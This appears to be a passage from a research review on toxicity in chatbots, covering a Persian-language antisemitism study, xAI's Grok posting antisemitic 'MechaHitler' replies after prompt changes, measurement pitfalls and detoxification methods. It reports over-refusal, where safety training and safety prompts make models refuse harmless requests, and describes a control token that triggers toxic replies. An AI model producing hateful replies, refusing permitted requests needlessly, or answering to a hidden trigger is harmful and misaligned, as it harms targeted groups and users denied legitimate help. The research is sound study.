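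The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026) gives the example of a question that used a derogatory Persian term to ask whether the United States had behaved towards Iran in a "Jewlike" way. In Persian, the chatbots treated this as a political science question and seldom mentioned antisemitism. Gemini answered that analysts usually explain states' actions by their interests and strategies, and that the user's terms came mostly from religious or historical literature.

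That reply accepts an insult as a neutral term, which is a milder version of the yea-sayer effect. The reply itself contains no insult, so a toxicity classifier would probably give it a very low score.

Other questions in the study have less to do with toxicity. English responses to a question about whether Iran spreads antisemitism nearly always acknowledged that it does, while Persian ones were vague or defended Iran. That is a serious failure of accuracy, but a vague answer about a government isn't abuse. The study covers only eight questions, most of them political, and the ADL decided what counted as a good response. It gives no rate of toxic replies in either language.

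The gap between the languages is still informative because the questions and chatbots were the same in each language. It also fits Aldahlawi and colleagues' finding that older models agreed with controversial opinions more often in Arabic than in English.

The difference could come from preference data with fewer examples in Persian than in English, or from the software around the model. ChatGPT gave nearly 300 links in its English responses and none in its Persian ones, so it may have searched the web only when answering in English and otherwise relied on its training. Sources wouldn't necessarily have helped, since Grok's citations included a *Star Trek* fan account and an account that seemed to impersonate Iran's supreme leader.

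A newer benchmark, Elevate, tests chatbots in conversations where a user brings a grievance. It comes from the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online. The foundation tested 11 chatbots, as its adviser Mackenzie Rice explains in *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, an interview with Jankowicz (2026). The most basic requirement is that a chatbot must not escalate a user's ideology, whether by endorsing it or by bringing it up. Agreeing with a hateful complaint would violate this, but so would some civil replies, so Elevate's failure rate isn't a toxicity rate. A conversation counts as a failure only when most of the judges mark it as one. As with Ali and colleagues' majority votes, this means a single judge's objection to a subtle remark doesn't change the result.

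### Grok in July 2025

Grok is also the best-known recent case of a deployed chatbot posting openly hateful messages. Its account on X, the social network that xAI owns, replies publicly when users tag it. On 8 July 2025, the account praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped the account from replying in text.

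In a statement on X on 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had added old instructions to the prompt, and xAI said the change was independent of the underlying language model. Its engineers tested which instructions caused the behaviour and singled out those that told Grok to be blunt and unafraid of offending "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging.

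This explanation is plausible because Grok's input on X includes other people's posts, and following an instruction to match their tone in a hateful thread means writing hateful replies. According to xAI, Grok prioritized the earlier posts in a thread when it should have responded responsibly or declined. A few sentences in Grok's input were enough to change how it spoke to everyone, without it having to learn from its users as Tay did.

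The instructions can't be the entire explanation, though, because they didn't mention Hitler or Jewish people. They could only bring out what the model could already write, and a model with stronger training against hate might have been blunt without becoming antisemitic. The ADL held its 25,000 chats after xAI had removed the instructions, and Grok still came last. That is only indirect evidence that the model itself contributed, because the test measured how well chatbots counter antisemitism, not how often they produce it unprompted.

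A safety test of the model alone would probably have missed the problem. To find it, xAI would have had to test Grok with the new instructions, in threads that already contained hateful posts.

### How 40% and almost zero can both be true

Meta reported that Llama 2-Chat responded toxically to at most 0.02% of ToxiGen's prompts, while Zhang and colleagues found rates of 34% to 40% for newer models on prompts from the same dataset. These rates aren't directly comparable because the teams tested different models and used different scorers. A classifier trained to detect hate against groups may judge a response very differently from Perspective. The teams may also have selected and presented the prompts differently.

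A single model can also produce very different numbers. These are four results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, one of them from Hawkins and colleagues' study of fine-tuning:

| Source | Prompts | What counts | Scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* | "Toxic" half-sentences | Prompts with at least one toxic response | Perspective | 62.8% |
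| Zhang and colleagues | ToxiGen | Toxic responses | Perspective | 39.5% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Mostly half-sentences, many chosen for severe toxicity | Toxic responses | Hate speech classifier | 4.1% |
| *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* | Non-toxic half-sentences | Prompts with at least one toxic response | Perspective | 2.6% |

The difference between 62.8% and 2.6% comes entirely from the prompts, since the model, scorer and metric were the same. Sampling also affects the results. If the researchers collected 25 responses for each prompt, the highest figure in the table could correspond to as few as 3.9% of individual responses. The hate speech classifier used for the 4.1% figure would not flag much of the swearing that Perspective scores as toxic.

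A model's developer can also change the result without training, by using the system prompt or a filter that checks replies before the user sees them. In Kini and colleagues' test, a system prompt prohibiting toxicity lowered the ordinary assistants' average score from 17.7 to 13.5. The wrong prompt can do a lot of harm, as xAI's instructions showed. OpenAI leaves such filters out of its published tests, so ChatGPT's users should see less hateful content than the scores imply. Someone who downloads a Llama model gets no filter unless they add one.

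How often people see toxic replies depends mostly on the mix of messages a chatbot receives. Suppose one message in a thousand resembles a hateful ToxiGen prompt, and the chatbot responds toxically to 40% of these and to one in 10,000 of all other messages. Out of a million messages, about 400 toxic replies would go to people who had sent something hateful and about 100 to everyone else. The overall rate would be 0.05%, compared with 40% on a stress test made up only of hateful prompts. A filter that caught nine out of ten toxic replies would lower the overall rate to 0.005% without making the model itself less toxic.

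## What reduces toxicity beyond RLHF, and at what cost?

Ordinary DPO almost eliminated toxic replies from Kim and Lee's model but also made it much more evasive. Their variant, adversarial DPO, is meant to reduce toxicity without this added evasiveness. Other researchers leave the trained model unchanged and alter its instructions, internal activity or output while someone is using it.

### Penalising the model's own toxic replies

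Adversarial DPO starts by training a model to be toxic on command, so that later training can penalise the toxic replies. Kim and Lee did this with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

1. **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model on ordinary conversations and on about 8,000 from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue that end in an unsafe reply. In the unsafe ones, they put a control token (a special marker) after the user's message, so the model learned to reply badly when it saw the marker.
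2. **Replies.** For each new conversation, the model wrote two replies without the marker and one with it.
3. **Labels.** Llama 2-Chat picked the better of the two unmarked replies. The researchers dropped pairs in which it found both good or both bad.
4. **Training.** The loss makes the preferred reply $y_w$ more probable relative to the rejected reply $y_l$ and the toxic reply $y_t$.

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a fixed copy of its starting point, and $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ the same copy with the marker in its input. Ordinary DPO uses only the first of these terms:

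$$R_\beta=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

$$R_\gamma=\gamma\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_t|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_t|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{tox}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(R_\beta+R_\gamma)\big]$$

The added term $R_\gamma$ is a second DPO comparison, with the toxic reply in place of the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{tox}}$ as the reference. Because the loss adds the two terms before applying $\sigma$, a large margin between the preferred and toxic replies weakens the training signal that separates the two ordinary replies, preferred and rejected. That may limit evasiveness, since Llama 2-Chat's choices between ordinary replies seem to have favoured evasion.

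GPT-4 judged the replies to 772 hostile conversations from Bot-Adversarial Dialogue and to a set of friendly ones:

| Model | Toxic, hostile | Evasive, hostile | Coherent, hostile | Evasive, friendly | Coherent, friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT without toxic examples | 4.7% | 35.1% | 86.0% | 9.4% | 91.3% |
| The same, then DPO | 0.1% | 56.0% | 91.5% | 23.7% | 81.5% |
| SFT with toxic examples | 13.3% | 31.7% | 73.8% | 2.2% | 98.5% |
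| The same, then DPO | 0.2% | 41.5% | 89.8% | 10.9% | 87.7% |
| The same, then adversarial DPO | 1.2% | 33.9% | 92.6% | 2.7% | 98.0% |

Adversarial DPO cut toxicity from 13.3% to 1.2% and raised evasiveness by only about two points. (Kim and Lee write that toxicity fell below 1%, but their table gives 1.2%.) The first step, which taught the model to be toxic on command, had also made it more toxic without the command, so part of the drop reversed that increase. Compared with the model that never saw the toxic examples, toxicity fell by about three quarters.

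The fairest comparison is with the ordinary DPO model in the fourth row, which had the same starting point. Adversarial DPO's advantage in evasiveness is 8 points over that model and 22 points over the DPO model in the second row, so about two thirds of the larger gap came from the different fine-tuning rather than the new loss. Ordinary DPO was also slightly less toxic, with one or two toxic replies compared with nine for adversarial DPO.

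In one published example, a user who has just lost their job threatens to burn down their boss's house. The DPO model replies that it needs to understand the question. The adversarial DPO model expresses sympathy, argues against violence and suggests talking to a friend or relative.

Kim and Lee trained each model only once, so another run might give a different gap. GPT-4's labels were also least reliable for evasiveness, with an F1 of 0.70 against three human annotators, compared with 0.78 for toxicity. GPT-4 was told to count any reply that could lead to harm as toxic, which is broader than rude or hateful language. The control token is a risk because anyone who discovers it can ask for toxic replies, and Kim and Lee advise strict controls on the model's use.

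### Why refusals spread to harmless messages

Kim and Lee suspect that DPO favours evasion when the preference labels mix many criteria, because a vague reply is a safe compromise. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a more mechanical reason. During safety training, refusals of toxic prompts and of prompts that only look toxic rise together, because the two kinds of prompt produce similar gradients. (A gradient is the direction in which training would adjust the parameters.)

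Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the log-probability of refusing a toxic prompt, and $g_s$ the same for a harmless prompt that resembles it. After a small training step of size $\eta$ towards refusing the toxic prompt, the log-probability of refusing the harmless one changes by approximately:

$$\Delta\log P(\text{refuse}\mid x_s)\approx \eta\; g_s\cdot g_t$$

If a harmful prompt and a harmless one produce similar gradients, training the model to refuse the first also makes it refuse the second more often. One pair in the paper consists of a question about eliminating jobs at a company and a question about "terminating people I don't like". The paper proposes contrastive refinement, which trains the model to tell such prompts apart, and reports fewer needless refusals with no loss of safety.

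### Training on a model's own corrections

Zhang and colleagues, who measured high toxicity rates for small Llama and Qwen assistants, also tried to lower them with a method called self-reflective detoxification:

1. The model continues prompts from ToxiGen, then picks out the words that made its own text toxic. The most frequent 50 become its signal list.
2. The model writes new continuations. Whenever it produces a word on the list, it checks whether the sentence is toxic, and if so rewrites it and carries on from the new version.
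3. DPO trains the model to prefer each rewritten sentence to the original.

The checking happens while the model builds its training data, so the finished chatbot runs at normal speed. The general knowledge test is MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects.

| Model | Toxic responses | Perplexity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.5% → 20.0% | 1.85 → 4.44 | 47.5% → 47.6% |
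| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 38.3% → 21.5% | 2.77 → 3.26 | 46.0% → 47.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 33.7% → 8.0% | 5.38 → 4.84 | 35.3% → 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 37.1% → 13.7% | 2.11 → 4.82 | 60.5% → 63.2% |

Perplexity rose for three of the models, but that may not be a loss of quality if they had been repeating their prompts before.

The improvement was much smaller on other text. On prompts from ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences with polite rewrites, the toxicity of the model trained on ToxiGen data fell only from 9.2% to 7.3%, a drop of a fifth, compared with three quarters on ToxiGen. But the model got better at recognising implicit hate in tweets (84% accuracy, up from 76%), an ability that filtering the training data tends to weaken.

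At the larger Llama models' size, building the data for 3,000 prompts took 6.5 hours, or about eight seconds per prompt. At that rate, all 20,000 prompts would take about 43 hours.

A rewrite can also remove the rude words but keep the contempt. One example in the rewriting instructions changes "These students are lazy and don't want to work" to a remark that the students may need more motivation and support. Rewriting pretraining text carries the same risk. In an example from Shao and colleagues, a threat to stab a Muslim family becomes a wish to "intervene harshly".

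### Safety instructions

A developer can add a safety instruction to the system prompt in minutes, and it barely slows the model. In Kini and colleagues' test, such an instruction made the ordinary assistants less toxic. It might work by helping a model judge messages better or by making it warier of all messages.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, and $z$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then:

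$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\,[z(H)+z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means refusals better distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower $c$ means the model refuses more readily, whatever the request.

They tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing or asking for clarification. Some prompts were vague, some gave explicit conditions, and some also told the model what to do when unsure. Between the vaguest and the most detailed prompts, the average $c$ fell from 0.51 to 0.36, while the average $d'$ barely changed, from 2.36 to 2.41. These averages correspond to refusal rates rising from about 75% to 80% for unsafe requests and from 4.6% to 5.8% for safe ones.

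The trade-off can be much worse. In *PsychoSafe* (2026), a safety prompt raised one model's refusal rate from 59.0% to 78.5% on unsafe requests, and from 13.2% to 24.0% on safe but suspicious-looking ones. By the same formulas, $d'$ rose only from 1.34 to 1.50 while $c$ fell from 0.44 to −0.04, so nearly all the change came from the model becoming more willing to refuse requests in general, not better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones.

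Instructions can also encourage replies that are better than a refusal, such as clarifying questions or limited, safe help. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's test, prompts about clarification raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47%, and prompts about safe help raised the share of limited, safe help from 2.8% to 6.8%. However, a language model classified the replies, and a human rater agreed with it on only 69% of a sample. The three frontier models also received just 28 to 30 requests each.

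These experiments measure refusals, not toxicity, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measures the two separately. Instructing a model to be respectful may cause fewer refusals than instructing it to be safe, but neither experiment compared the two instructions.

### Removing toxic directions while the model writes

Activation edits that imitate DPO adjust thousands of neurons. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, change only the last layer's output, in four steps:

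1. The model continues 2,000 toxic prompts, and a classifier scores each whole continuation.
2. The researchers remove one token at a time. If the score falls by at least 0.5, they count that token as toxic.
3. For each toxic token, they compute the direction in the last layer's activity that would most increase the token's probability. From all these directions, they extract the 1,024 most important.
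4. During use, they weaken the part of the activity $h$ that lies along these directions, using the projection $P$ onto them and a strength $\beta$:

$$h'=h-\beta Ph$$

The edit lowered Mistral-7B's average toxicity score on "challenging" half-sentences from RealToxicityPrompts from 50.4 to 31.4, on a scale of 0 to 100. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 9.2, generation slowed by 3%, and average accuracy on seven other tasks barely changed. Another version applies the edit only when a small classifier predicts that the next token will be toxic. This reduced toxicity further, to 28.6, and raised perplexity less, to 8.6, presumably because it leaves harmless text alone.

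The method barely changed GPT-2 medium's score, which fell from 54.3 to 53.9. Singh and colleagues conclude that small models lack the capacity for this kind of control. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 medium's activation vectors have only 1,024 dimensions, so if the team kept 1,024 directions for this model too, the edit slightly shrank the whole vector without targeting any particular direction.

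In step 3, if the output layer is linear, the direction for a token is its vocabulary vector minus the average of all the vocabulary vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities. The edit therefore makes particular words less likely, so it should work well on swearing but less well on contempt expressed in ordinary words.

### Classifiers that steer, block or rewrite

A classifier can steer a reply during generation by influencing the choice of each token. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) adds $\beta$ times a token's civility score to its logit, the number from which the model computes the token's probability. With $\beta=50$, if one token scores 0.1 lower than another, its probability relative to the other falls by a factor of $e^{5}$, or about 150.

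Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, compared RAD with their own method, TIDE, which alters the numerical representation of the prompt. TIDE tries small random changes, scores the resulting continuations and adjusts the representation in the direction that lowers toxicity, stopping once the score is below 0.5. The table gives results for GPT-2 Large on the "challenging" half-sentences. The toxic rate is the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation out of three, not 25.

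| Method | Toxic rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.9% | 4.13 |
| GeDi, an older classifier-guided method | 25.0% | 7.46 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 12.0% | 5.50 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 4.6% | 7.21 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 5.53 |

TIDE's 0.3% toxicity figure is less surprising given that the method searches until Perspective scores the text as non-toxic, and the evaluation also uses Perspective. When toxicity was measured with Detoxify instead, TIDE still produced less of it than the other methods at similar perplexity. TIDE takes about nine seconds, which is slow for a conversation, while RAD takes one. It will also need a new scorer when Perspective closes.

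Blocking a finished reply is simpler and works with any model. Welbl and colleagues' output filter lowered toxicity further even after strict data filtering, but it needed up to four attempts per reply. Filters can also block many harmless replies. Suppose a chatbot sends 500 toxic replies in a million, and a filter catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of harmless replies. It stops 450 toxic replies and about 10,000 harmless ones, or 22 for each toxic one. The 1% false alarm rate is quite optimistic, since Perspective flagged 3.3% of harmless news comments in Hartmann and colleagues' test.

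Si and colleagues found that many toxic replies follow messages that look harmless, so filtering users' messages cannot prevent them all. An input filter may also block someone who quotes a colleague's insult and asks how to respond.

A system could rewrite a flagged reply instead of discarding it. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) has a language model propose several rewrites in different roles, and separate critics that aren't given the roles score them. The system discards any rewrite that changes the meaning too much or reads badly, then picks the best of the rest, with at most one further repair. On ParaDetox, it scored 0.66 on a measure that combines civility, meaning and fluency, about 0.05 above an open-ended rewriting loop, with 28% fewer requests to the model. Needing several requests per reply is still a drawback, and the test used toxic sentences, not chatbot replies in context.

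### Who sets the threshold

Someone has to decide how likely an insult must be before the system steps in. Suppose a missed insult does harm $C_m$ and a needless block does harm $C_b$. If the classifier's probability $p$ is accurate, blocking does less expected harm when:

$$p>\frac{C_b}{C_b+C_m}$$

The usual toxicity cut-off of 0.5 gives equal weight to missing an insult and flagging a harmless reply. If missing an insult is nine times worse, the cut-off should be 0.1. A homework helper for children and a tool for writing crime fiction should presumably have different cut-offs.

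In practice, several parties set the threshold for acceptable toxicity without agreeing on a number, and the user usually has no say. The model's developer sets it through the preference data, the app's developer through the system prompt and filters, and the toxicity scorer's developer through score calibration.

Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tried to give readers one without retraining the model. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot replies from 0 to 100, to estimate each user's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. If $\rho_{u,r}$ is user $u$'s rating of reply $r$, and $\tau_c(r)$ is Perspective's score for kind $c$, the sensitivity is:

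$$s_{u,c}=\frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}},\qquad d_{u,r}=1-\frac{\rho_{u,r}}{100}$$

Replies that a user dislikes count for more, so a user who rates insulting replies low gets a high score for insults. The researchers then adapted Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in seven ways, including personalised instructions, rewritten prompts, steering, and a classifier that picks the most suitable of eight replies. They measured how far each reply's toxicity scores were from those of the reply the user had liked best.

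All seven methods narrowed the gap between the scores, by 28% to 47%. Personalised instructions with examples narrowed it most, but mostly by making replies milder for everyone, with little extra improvement on the kinds of toxicity each user was most sensitive to. Activation steering, classifier-guided decoding and choosing among eight replies were better targeted but achieved smaller reductions overall. The personalised instructions gave the lowest score on the general knowledge test. Rewriting the prompts made the match worse for mixed-race users, though some groups were small.

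The sensitivity measure has a serious weakness. As Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge, a user's profile partly reflects which replies they happened to see. A user who saw only replies with an insult score of 0.1 gets a sensitivity of 0.1, however strongly they dislike insults. A user who saw replies scoring 0.1 and 0.5 and rated them equally gets 0.3.

### One standard or many

The best argument for personal thresholds is that a common standard isn't neutral. It averages over people who disagree, as the men and women in Ali and colleagues' study did, and may suppress a minority's dialect, reclaimed slurs or counterspeech. Some people, such as a novelist writing a bully's lines, also have good reasons to want harsh language.

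However, a user who consents to being sworn at can't consent on behalf of other people. A chatbot personalised for someone who enjoys jokes about people from the next town would please that user but leave the people it mocks worse off. Diaconescu and colleagues warn that loose controls could amplify abuse, and that profiles inferred from past ratings could keep reinforcing a mistaken guess about the user. They recommend personalisation only within broader safety limits. It would be sensible to let users choose how bluntly a chatbot speaks to them, but keep a common standard for how it speaks about others. Perspective's separate scores for profanity and attacks on identity could in principle support this division, though they are error-prone.

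### The methods compared

These effects come from different models, tests and scales, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Only Kim and Lee's models were tested on conversations of several turns, and they generated just one new reply to each recorded conversation.

| Method | Where it acts | Measured effect | Cost | Multi-turn test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, after SFT with toxic examples (Kim and Lee) | Training | Toxic replies 13.3% → 0.2% | Evasive replies 31.7% → 41.5% | Yes |
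| Adversarial DPO (Kim and Lee) | Training | Toxic replies 13.3% → 1.2% | Evasive replies 31.7% → 33.9%; a control token that triggers toxicity | Yes |
| Self-reflective detoxification (Zhang and colleagues) | Training, on the model's own corrections | Toxic responses 39.5% → 20.0% (Llama 3.1 8B) | Hours of computing; perplexity 1.85 → 4.44 | No |
| Safety prompt (*PsychoSafe*) | Instructions | Refusals of unsafe requests 59.0% → 78.5%; toxicity not measured | Refusals of safe requests 13.2% → 24.0% | No |
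| Subspace intervention (Singh and colleagues) | Last layer's activity | Average toxicity score 50.4 → 31.4 (Mistral-7B) | Perplexity 7.7 → 9.2; 3% slower | No |
| RAD, β = 50 (Saglam and Kalogerias) | Choice of each token | Toxic rate 63.9% → 12.0% | Perplexity 4.13 → 5.50; about one second | No |
| TIDE (Saglam and Kalogerias) | Representation of the prompt | Toxic rate 63.9% → 0.3% | Perplexity 4.13 → 5.53; about nine seconds | No |
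| Output filter (Welbl and colleagues) | Finished text | Toxicity probability 0.17 → 0.01, after data filtering | Up to four attempts; false alarms | No |
| *AMEND* (Wang) | Finished text | Combined quality score of 0.66 | Several model requests per text | No |
| Personalised instructions (Diaconescu and colleagues) | Instructions | Toxicity scores 47% closer to the user's preferred reply | Lowest general knowledge score of the seven methods | No |
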